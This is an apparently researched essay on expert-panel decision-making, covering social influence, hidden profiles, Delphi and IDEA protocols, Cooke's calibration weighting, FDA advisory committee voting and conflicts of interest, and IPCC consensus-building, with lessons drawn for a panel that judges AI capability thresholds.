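Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about whether people should see each other's estimates. In the first, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. Each student answered each question five times, and some saw the others' estimates between rounds. Those students' answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become clearly more accurate. The main harm was that the spread of answers no longer fairly reflected how uncertain the group should have been.

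Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran an online experiment with over 1,300 people. In some groups, each person saw the estimates of a few other members, and everyone had equal influence. The average estimate in these groups became more accurate. In other groups, everyone saw the same central person's estimate, and the average moved towards that estimate whether or not this made it more accurate.

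The difference depends on which experts change their estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and four experts estimate 98, 72, 70 and 60, for an average of 75. If each moves halfway to the average, it stays at 75, though the experts look more united. If the expert at 98 keeps her estimate because she knows the subject, and the other three move halfway to the average, it rises to about 78. But if the expert at 60 is the eminent chair and everyone else moves halfway towards his estimate, the average falls to 67.5.

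Becker and colleagues found that people with better estimates tended to revise them less, which is why equal influence helped. This pattern seems likely to hold when people have some sense of how much they know. It could fail on a new question where the most confident experts are no more accurate than the rest, and their reluctance to revise would then make the group's estimate worse.

### Real and assigned dissent

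Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps a group find evidence it would otherwise miss. Students in 135 groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. However, the information each student received made the other candidates look better than the best one.

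All 19 groups with full information chose the best candidate. With a hidden profile, the result depended on what members thought before they met:

| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

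Disagreement helped even when every member of the group was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members announced their preferences, found that they matched and chose that candidate without mentioning any information. The improvement from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance, so its size is uncertain. The effect of having one member who is right is better established, although the researchers couldn't assign those members entirely at random.

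Since a panel can't count on disagreement, people often suggest appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's favoured answer. Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with having a person who really held the minority view. The real dissenter led others to think of more and better solutions. The devil's advocate tended to make them think of further arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because nobody has to persuade someone who is playing a part. But the experiment measured people's thoughts, and having more ideas doesn't necessarily lead a group to better decisions.

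Experiments that did measure decisions give more support for using a devil's advocate. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal friction. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment in which each member had to argue for a different candidate. This brought out more of the unshared information but did not improve the decisions.

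Assigned dissent is probably better than none, but a panel would do better to include people who already disagree. Nicholson and colleagues prompted doubt another way, by asking groups to imagine that their decision had failed and to explain why. Groups that did this exchanged more information and made better hiring decisions. Nobody has to play the dissenter, so the exercise might avoid some of the friction.

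### Estimating before and after discussion

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s so that experts could learn from each other's views without the pressure of a meeting. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, ideally with reasons, and then revise their own. They usually do this for two or more rounds, and the final answer is typically the median.

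Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. These results favor Delphi, but the procedures varied widely, and in many of the studies students answered general-knowledge questions. Students who know little may gain from seeing an average in a way that specialists would not.

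The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds discussion. Experts first study a question and privately estimate the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and how likely the truth is to lie in that range. They then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss the differences, while a facilitator makes sure that they all interpret the question the same way. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers average these.

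Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They asked 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef and then waited for the results. The groups' pooled estimates nearly always beat those of individual members, and estimates improved from the first round to the second. The study had no comparison groups that simply held a meeting, so it can't show how much better the protocol is than ordinary discussion.

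Collecting private estimates first keeps them independent, but the hidden-profile experiments give a reason not to show them to the group too soon. A panel could seal the estimates, spend its first session only on evidence, and reveal them afterwards. This would combine the advantages of independent estimates and delayed disclosure, although no experiment described here has tested this exact sequence.

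A larger test began in 2011, when a US government research agency launched a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing groups, randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in online teams. Team members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning, but each still gave a separate probability. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the teams were 23% more accurate than the individuals in the first year. The forecasters also got regular scores that showed them when they had been wrong, which a panel judging AI capability may lack.

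### Weighting experts by their record

These methods usually give every expert's answer the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed an alternative that weights experts' answers by their scores on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. These questions should come from the experts' own field. Scientists have used the method to estimate, for example, how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level.

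For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten true answers should fall between the low and high values, split evenly around the middle one. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, and an expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

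Suppose three experts have answered ten calibration questions:

| Expert | True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, and above it | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |

The accuracy score is calculated from the share s of true answers in each of the four positions and the expected share p, which is 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four positions, multiplied by twice the number of questions, is 1.5 for expert A. The score is the probability of a result at least that large, which is 0.68 in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom. Expert B was twice as precise as A, but six of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, so B has almost no influence.

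Suppose that A puts the probability of a crossing at 15%, B at 1% and C at 10%. The simple average is about 9%, and the weighted average is about 13%. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the panel should act when the probability exceeds 10%, so the choice of average determines whether it acts. The weights are also sensitive to single answers. If one of the answers in the upper part of A's ranges had instead fallen below its range, A's accuracy score would drop to 0.30 and A's weight to 39%.

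In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke tested whether weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions works better than weighting them equally. For each of 33 studies, they calculated the weights from some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, since testing them on the same questions would prove little. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. An earlier test by Clemen (2008), on 14 studies, had found no convincing advantage. The later test used more data, but Cooke invented the method it evaluated.

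The scores are useful even to a panel that weights everyone equally. About 70% of the 320 experts in those 33 studies were so poorly calibrated that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly by chance less than 5% of the time. Most had given ranges that were too narrow. Without calibration questions, a panel cannot tell which of its members make this error.

### From the laboratory to an expert panel

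Students are better stand-ins for experts on some points than on others. In Bond and Smith's review, 105 of the 133 experiments used students and 15 used other people, and the two groups conformed about equally. Physicians also fail to share information in much the way students do. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), the members of 24 medical teams saw different versions of a patient interview. The teams made more wrong diagnoses when the crucial facts appeared in only one version. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of physicians brought up shared facts more often and earlier than unshared ones, and teams that pooled more unshared facts diagnosed patients more accurately.

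These physicians were diagnosing an invented patient, and their careers didn't depend on the answer. A laboratory group usually has only minutes to decide, with no reputation to protect and no company waiting for the result, so experiments probably understate the pressures on a real panel. They may also understate a panel's abilities, because the students who chose a pilot had to work from memory, while panel members can circulate documents and continue the next day.

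Pooling separate judgments has worked well for medical experts. MDedge's *Physician Groups Produce More Accurate Diagnoses than Individuals* reports a study of 1,572 cases in which the combined answers of nine people were 85.6% accurate, compared with 62.5% for individuals. If nine people who are each right 62.5% of the time vote independently on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 78% of the time. The medical groups probably did better because there are many possible wrong diagnoses, so mistaken physicians give different answers while those who are right agree. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a yes-or-no question, so mistaken experts all give the same answer.

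Groups may also behave differently when they believe a question can't be settled. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave students a murder mystery and told some groups that the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit and others that they were not. When the critical clues were divided among the members, the groups told the clues were sufficient identified the culprit more often. An AI panel that regards its question as a matter of opinion might therefore stop looking for evidence too early.

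A panel could score its members on calibration questions, such as predicting next month's test results or the outcome of a laboratory trial. Colson and Cooke's tests suggest that experts who do well on some questions of this kind will do well on others. But the scores would not show whether those experts are also better at judging if a model could help someone build a weapon, and no panel can check that without waiting for the harm it is supposed to prevent.

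## Voting records of FDA advisory committees

Unlike the students in most experiments, members of the FDA's advisory committees vote on real drugs and medical devices, under their own names, in front of the company, reporters and patients. The agency publishes full transcripts, which show how each member voted and, for the earlier years, in what order. In 2007 it changed the voting rule for all these committees at once, so researchers can compare similar panels under the old and new rules.

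### From briefing papers to a vote

The FDA decides many applications without an advisory committee. It tends to convene one when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, or when the product is controversial. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two committees that each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. Standing members serve for up to four years. A non-voting member from the drug industry may also sit on the committee. The agency can add temporary members for a single meeting, and often does. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voting members at 88 meetings.

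Before a meeting, the company and the agency each write briefing papers, and the agency sets the questions. The meeting usually lasts a day. The company presents its evidence, agency staff present their own analysis, and committee members question both. The public can also speak. The committee then discusses each question, and every member votes yes or no or abstains. The vote is advisory, and the agency can decide against it.

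### The vote on Vioxx

In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx over safety concerns, and critics attacked the FDA for not acting first. In February 2005 the agency asked a joint committee of 32 members whether Vioxx could return to the market. Seventeen voted that its balance of risks and benefits supported selling it, so one switched vote would have removed the majority.

*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a study of the committee members' finances that the New York Times commissioned. It found that ten of the 32 members had ties to one or more drug companies. Most of these ties were to Pfizer, which had two similar painkillers before the same committee. Critics concluded that the industry had captured the advisers as well as the agency.

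A different problem in the transcript is that six of the 17 members who voted yes qualified their answers. Members voted aloud, one after another, and could add remarks. One said only "Yes, but", and another had reservations. A third wanted a lower dose, a fourth would have approved the drug only for children, and two wanted restrictions that they didn't specify. Urfalino and Costa argue that the last four were answering a different question, since the FDA had asked about a specific dose for adults in general. Only 11 of the 32 members gave an unqualified yes. An AI panel could easily produce a similar result if it had to vote on a loosely worded threshold.

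### Voting together instead of in turn

Committee members began voting simultaneously in August 2007, at first often by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member states their vote for the record and explains it only after the count. The agency's guidance mentions a risk of "momentum", in which early votes sway later ones, and cites the economic theory of herding. The new procedure also stops members from changing the question while they answer it.

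Unanimous votes became less common after FDA advisory committees switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Newham and Midjord's *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* covers 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*, found a similar fall, from 45% to 26%, in 1,091 questions between 1999 and 2016. After adjustment for changes in the committees, products and questions, the estimated fall was smaller, from 45% to 32%, so about a third of the raw drop probably had causes other than the voting change.

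A panel may vote unanimously because its members are herding or because the evidence is clear. Newham and Midjord use the order of the votes to tell the two apart. Suppose that seven of ten members vote yes and three vote no. If they all rely on their own evidence and are equally well informed, the three noes are as likely to come first as last. If some members follow their colleagues, early votes lead to more votes of the same kind, which makes long runs of yeses or noes more common. The simultaneous votes provide a baseline, because they show how often members agree when they have nobody to follow.

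The model estimates four things together. The share of yes votes on a question indicates how promising the product looked to everyone at the outset. The overall level of agreement indicates how good the members' own evidence was. A member who votes no on most questions is probably cautious. Any remaining pattern in the order of sequential votes indicates how many members take earlier votes into account.

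The estimates show how a herd vote happens. If each member's own evidence is scored from 0 (strongly against the drug) to 1 (strongly for it), a typical member who starts from even odds votes yes when her score is above 0.56. The cut-off is a little over one half because members are slightly cautious. If she also takes earlier votes into account, and a run of yeses has already raised the probability that yes is the right answer to 80%, her cut-off falls to 0.31. With a score between 0.31 and 0.56, she then votes yes although she would have voted no on her own evidence.

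Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of committee members are willing to follow earlier votes in this way, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. Most of the time, a member's own evidence agreed with the earlier votes or was strong enough to outweigh them. With about 13 votes per question, 9% is roughly one herd vote per question, which is enough to turn a 12–1 split into a unanimous verdict. In simulations that start from even odds, this amount of herding raises the share of unanimous verdicts from 9% to 25%.

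Temporary members were more likely to be followers than regular members (55% versus 38%). This is a concern for a panel that brings in a specialist for one meeting, because it may most need that person's independent judgment. Patient representatives were the least likely to follow, at 32%, though that estimate is imprecise.

Newham and Midjord also conclude that simultaneous voting gives the right answer more often, especially when members' evidence is weak. That conclusion depends on their model. They estimate that a member's own evidence points the wrong way 20% of the time, but they base this on how often members agree, not on what later happened to the drugs. Members who all shared an error would therefore appear well informed in the model.

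### Better discussions, and who speaks first

The *Management Science* researchers think most studies of the reform overlook the discussion before the vote. A member who has to vote at the same time as her colleagues has a stronger reason to question them beforehand, because she can't learn what they think by hearing their votes first. After the switch to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that speakers addressed to a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal.

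The researchers measured how varied each discussion was by using software that places words with similar meanings close together in a 100-dimensional space, then calculating how widely the transcript's words were spread. Discussions became more varied after 2007, and more varied discussions were less likely to end in a unanimous vote. The researchers estimated that 52.5% of the reform's effect on unanimity came through this change in discussion. The remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

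The exact share is uncertain because a wider vocabulary is only a proxy for more information, and there was no control group, since all the committees switched together. Other FDA rules, including those on conflicts of interest, changed at about the same time. The main results held when the analysis covered only the three years on either side of the switch, and when it compared meetings with the same chair. If these results are right, the 9% figure understates the damage from sequential voting, because Newham and Midjord's model leaves out any effect of the voting rule on what members learn before they vote.

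The study also offers rare evidence on whether the advice improved. It followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved:

| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning, the FDA's strongest | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
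| Already had a boxed warning, which the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so they weren't simply becoming stricter. Problems with older drugs have had more time to emerge, but the difference in first boxed warnings remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The other two differences were not statistically significant. There were only 11 withdrawals in total, probably too few to show whether the reform prevented any.

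Simultaneous voting doesn't change who speaks first in the discussion. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied non-unanimous votes by one FDA panel, on heart and circulation devices, at meetings between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where the panel voted simultaneously.

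This looks like the opposite of herding, in which late voters join the majority. The first speakers may shape the majority view and so rarely end up outside it, while members who disagree and speak late have little chance to persuade the others. Alternatively, the panel may have seated certain kinds of members at the end of the table. This is less likely because Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' education or regular status in their larger set of committees. The seating result comes from one panel, and the evidence for simultaneous votes is fairly weak (p = 0.045).

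### Members with ties to companies

The Vioxx vote made it look obvious that money sways experts. The larger studies give a less tidy picture.

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for the company whose drug was under review were 1.49 times as high for members with a financial interest only in that company as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board only for that company. If members with no ties voted for the company 60% of the time, the corresponding rates would be 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more favourable than members with no ties.

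This doesn't prove that the ties caused the votes. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a panel, because the member is likely to favour the company either way.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members who had conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those who had conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to do so. Pham-Kanter's results suggest a possible reason. A broad definition probably includes more people who work with many companies, and these may be sought-after experts who don't depend on any one company.

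Cooper and Golec also found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of members fell sharply and votes for approval increased. If the excluded members had been the main source of bias towards the industry, approval votes should have fallen. Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007, around the time committees began to vote simultaneously, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate.

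Other studies don't resolve the disagreement. In 2006, Peter Lurie, who now heads the consumer group CSPI, found a "small" relationship between some kinds of conflict of interest and voting. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of studies published up to November 2024, found mixed evidence about committee members and much stronger evidence about the public speakers at these meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

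Conflict rules may also miss indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

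A panel would be sensible to consider the kind of financial tie a member has as well as its value. Urfalino and Costa note that the FDA's 2008 rules simply added up a member's income from shares, consulting and research contracts, and normally barred anyone with more than $50,000 in conflicting interests. Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests that a modest tie to one company could be more worrying than larger ties to several. Outsiders can't tell how the FDA now weighs these ties. GAO found that the agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it as of March 2026.

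### Why members sign their votes

Urfalino and Costa found that hardly anyone, even among the FDA's fiercest critics, proposes secret ballots to protect committee members from company influence. They explain this with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's distinction between voters who depend on someone else and voters who have their own interest in the outcome. A doctor may fear that a company will stop offering her research contracts if she votes against its drug. A secret ballot would protect her because the company could not find out how she voted. But a doctor who owns the company's shares gains from an approval whether or not anyone knows his vote, so secrecy would only hide a suspicious pattern from the public.

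The FDA and its critics assume that nearly all ties to a company lead experts to share its outlook, rather than put them under pressure to vote its way, which makes open voting look better. Urfalino and Costa mostly agree, because they think a long working relationship tends to have that effect, but they admit that they have no systematic data on this. In AI, outside researchers may need a company's permission to study its models, so ties that put experts under pressure could be more common, and the case for secret voting correspondingly stronger.

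Another argument against secrecy is that a secret ballot protects nobody when the vote is unanimous. They counted 17 unanimous votes out of 38 in the two and a half years before the reform. After the reform, only about 26% to 29% of votes were unanimous, so the argument is weaker now because a secret ballot would hide individual votes most of the time.

The FDA's stated reason is that the public should be able to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is. However, members' explanations are often brief. Urfalino and Costa found that many members gave no reasons in the years before the reform, and that others mentioned a single point without saying why it was decisive.

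In Visser and Swank's model, experts who care about their reputations hide their disagreements from outsiders. Yet members of FDA committees have disagreed openly on about seven in ten questions since 2007. Voting publicly under their own names doesn't force members to appear unanimous, though they may still hold back in other ways.

Some FDA officials have doubted the value of voting at all. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants to keep the votes, quotes Robert Califf, then the agency's commissioner, as saying in 2023 that committees do not exist "to produce gladiator votes". Other officials defended the votes a year later, saying they make the committee's view clear (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*).

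A yes-or-no vote does not record how sure a member was. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read the explanations for 990 votes on cancer drugs. Members described the choice as difficult in 9.3% of the explanations. One said, "It was 51-49 in my head", but that vote counted the same as one from a colleague who had no doubts.

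How often members expressed difficulty depended heavily on the wording of the question. They did so in about 4% of votes on whether the agency should approve a drug, 9% of votes on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and 19% of votes on whether to withdraw or keep an approved use. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no votes capture members' views well enough in most cases. But they could count only the doubts that members chose to mention, so the 9.3% figure may be too low.

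### How often the FDA follows the advice

The FDA usually does what its committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's actions matched 88% of committee votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021. The *Management Science* study reports that the agency followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. Herding that makes a divided committee look unanimous may therefore give its advice more weight than the evidence warrants.

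Researchers seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisory committees are more cautious. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, the FDA was stricter in three quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues, however, found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug after a negative vote than to refuse one after a positive vote.

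Most of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited. Daval and colleagues checked what had happened to new drugs at two points:

| Committee's vote | Agency's action after one year | Agency's action by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

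(The later figures leave out eight votes that a second committee vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had disagreed with its advisers over 30 drugs and was stricter than they were in 22 of those cases, which is very close to the three quarters reported by Zhang and colleagues. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug that the committee had voted against. The median time from a negative vote to approval was almost two years, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review the drug again. A panel's power to vote against approval has little effect if the drug can later be approved without consulting the panel again.

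High agreement doesn't show that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues note that members may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may have organised the committee to get the answer it wanted. In Newham and Midjord's data, members were 14 percentage points less likely to vote yes when the agency's own reviewer was negative than when the reviewer was neutral, and 18 points more likely when the reviewer was positive. Members may have been deferring to the reviewer, or they may have seen the same strengths and weaknesses in the evidence.

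The agency also chooses which drugs a committee sees, so it can avoid a committee's advice when it expects that advice to be unwelcome. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and they cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

### Aducanumab

The best-known case in which the FDA overruled its advisers is its approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. When a committee reviewed the drug in November 2020, the evidence that it slowed decline was weak, but patients had few alternatives. The committee voted almost unanimously against it.

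In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because of an indirect sign that it may work. In this case, the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, is a co-author of Daval and colleagues' study, in which they warn that overruling advisers without adequate justification can damage the agency's reputation.

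Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. The drug had sold poorly, and the company did not cite safety or efficacy. Biogen's decision therefore doesn't prove that the committee was right, although people may remember it that way.

Approvals after a negative vote are uncommon. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a study that found only six in six years. But aducanumab shows how little an advisory panel can do once the agency has decided. The drug still went on sale, though the public vote made the decision embarrassing and gave critics a record to cite.

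### Whether the committees were right

Doctors may eventually discover that a drug a committee recommended is dangerous, but a good drug that a committee wrongly rejects usually never reaches the market, so nobody learns what it would have done. The *Management Science* study could therefore count only mistaken recommendations. An AI panel's false alarms would be just as hard to identify as mistaken rejections.

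Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, try to estimate both kinds of error with a model of how members learn during a meeting. They use software to turn what the company and agency presenters said into evidence for or against each product. From this they estimate that seven of 15 committees had more than an 80% chance of eventually making the right recommendation and four had less than a 50% chance.

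Those figures depend heavily on the committees' own view of the evidence, because the software learned what counts as favourable from the reasons members gave for their votes. If a whole committee misread a certain kind of trial, the software could learn the same mistake. The comparison between committees is probably more informative than the percentages. The four weakest committees did very well with either good products or bad ones, and badly with the other kind. For example, a committee might approve nearly all the good drugs but also many bad ones. Canen and Iaryczower attribute this almost entirely to how members weighed approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, rather than to the quality of their information, so better evidence would not have helped those committees much.

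They also used the model to test changes to the rules. Replacing members with government scientists, or making it easier to end the discussion, improved some committees and made others worse. Cutting discussion time made nearly all of them worse.

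## How the IPCC reaches agreement and what gets lost

Scientists writing an IPCC report must produce a text they can all accept, and governments must then agree on every line of its summary. An FDA committee, by contrast, can finish its work with a 17 to 15 vote. The rules for IPCC summaries allow formal minority reports, but hardly anyone uses them (Hulme, *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, 2022). The IPCC therefore shows how pressure toward consensus affects experts who can't settle a disagreement by voting. The best-documented loss, a warning about Antarctic ice, occurred in the scientists' own deliberations, although governments get most of the blame for weakening IPCC reports.

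### Two rounds of agreement

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Over several years, each group's authors assess the published research and write chapters, while outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), acceptance means that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, although nobody has negotiated them line by line. But governments must approve every line of the summary for policymakers, which condenses more than 1,000 pages into about 30.

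*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how IPCC delegates agree on a report's summary. The chairs project the draft on a screen, and each passage's authors sit on the podium and explain the evidence behind it. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each change fits the underlying chapter. If delegates can't agree, those most concerned meet the authors in a side room to try to work out a compromise. The session is meant to last about five days and usually ends with an all-night sitting. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), the authors can edit the chapters afterwards only to make minor corrections or to keep them consistent with the summary.

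Political pressure starts long before this session. Governments elect the IPCC's leaders, nominate authors, approve each report's outline and comment on drafts. Crippa and Bayer argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026) that national ties between authors and governments can bias a report. Merner, who attended a planning meeting in China on behalf of an advocacy group, reports in *Delays and Disagreements* (2025) that delegates were already weakening scientific language there.

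Chapter authors face pressure mostly from other scientists. They have a deadline, need to agree, and know that critics will look for exaggeration. In the approval session, the pressure comes from negotiators, many of whom also represent their countries in the UN climate talks and expect the summary's wording to come up there.

A delegation's main leverage is delay, because the chairs need an approved text by the end of the week. In 1995 Saudi Arabia's delegates skipped a side meeting and then objected to the wording it produced. They relented when faced with being the only country named in a dissenting footnote. Influence is also very uneven. Hughes found that India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the EU and its members made 59% of the recorded interventions in the three working-group sessions of the latest assessment. Most countries send a single delegate, who can't attend two side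 meetings at once.

Some scientists defend the process. Chris Field, who co-chaired a working group, calls it "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, because scientists can test their explanations on the people who will use them. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* adds that approval gives governments ownership of the content. But that ownership has limits. At the 2018 climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to welcome an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

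### The range that everyone accepts

For their book *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes, Jamieson and colleagues studied how scientists reached their conclusions in assessments of acid rain, the ozone hole and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists tended to underestimate how severe a threat was and how fast it might develop. However, they found no fraud and little reason to doubt the results overall.

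Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, an article about the book, explains one cause with an example. Most of a group think that some quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that it could be between 1 and 10, so the group agrees on that range. The agreed range leaves out the possibility of 100, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

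The part of the range that is left out may matter more than the part the experts agree on. Suppose six of nine experts expect a value of about 5, while the other three think 5 is most likely but see a 20% chance of 100. Averaged across the group, the chance of 100 is about 7%, and the expected value is about 11. A reader who sees only the agreed range would probably guess about 5.

The same thing can happen with a verdict. Suppose six members of an AI panel put the probability of a crossing at 2% and three put it at 40%. All nine can honestly sign a statement that the model has probably not crossed the threshold. But their average is about 15%, which is high enough to justify acting if a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Readers who rely on the statement alone would wrongly conclude that no action is needed.

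The same mechanism would also remove a low value, such as 0.1, that only a few experts thought possible. The result is an understatement only when experts disagree mainly about how bad things could get, which is common for climate extremes and seems likely for AI.

A group can also agree by widening its range. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, 2024) gives an example from the IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2013. Climate models and records of ancient climates seemed to rule out less than 2°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, while studies of recent temperatures suggested lower values. The IPCC settled on a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C to cover both. Consensus therefore doesn't have to exclude extreme values, but somebody has to persuade the majority to include a possibility it doubts.

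Scientific American reports that many scientists fear officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Some prefer to give no estimate at all when the data conflict. Scientists face less pressure to agree in ordinary academic work, where they can win attention by contradicting a famous colleague and rarely have to reach agreement by a deadline.

### The fear of crying wolf

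The need to agree doesn't fully explain why the errors would lean one way. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) propose that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. On an AI panel, this would mean fearing a false alarm more than a missed crossing, whatever harm each would do.

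One of their cases is a February 1992 warning from NASA scientists, who had found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and said an ozone hole could open there that spring. The science was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011.

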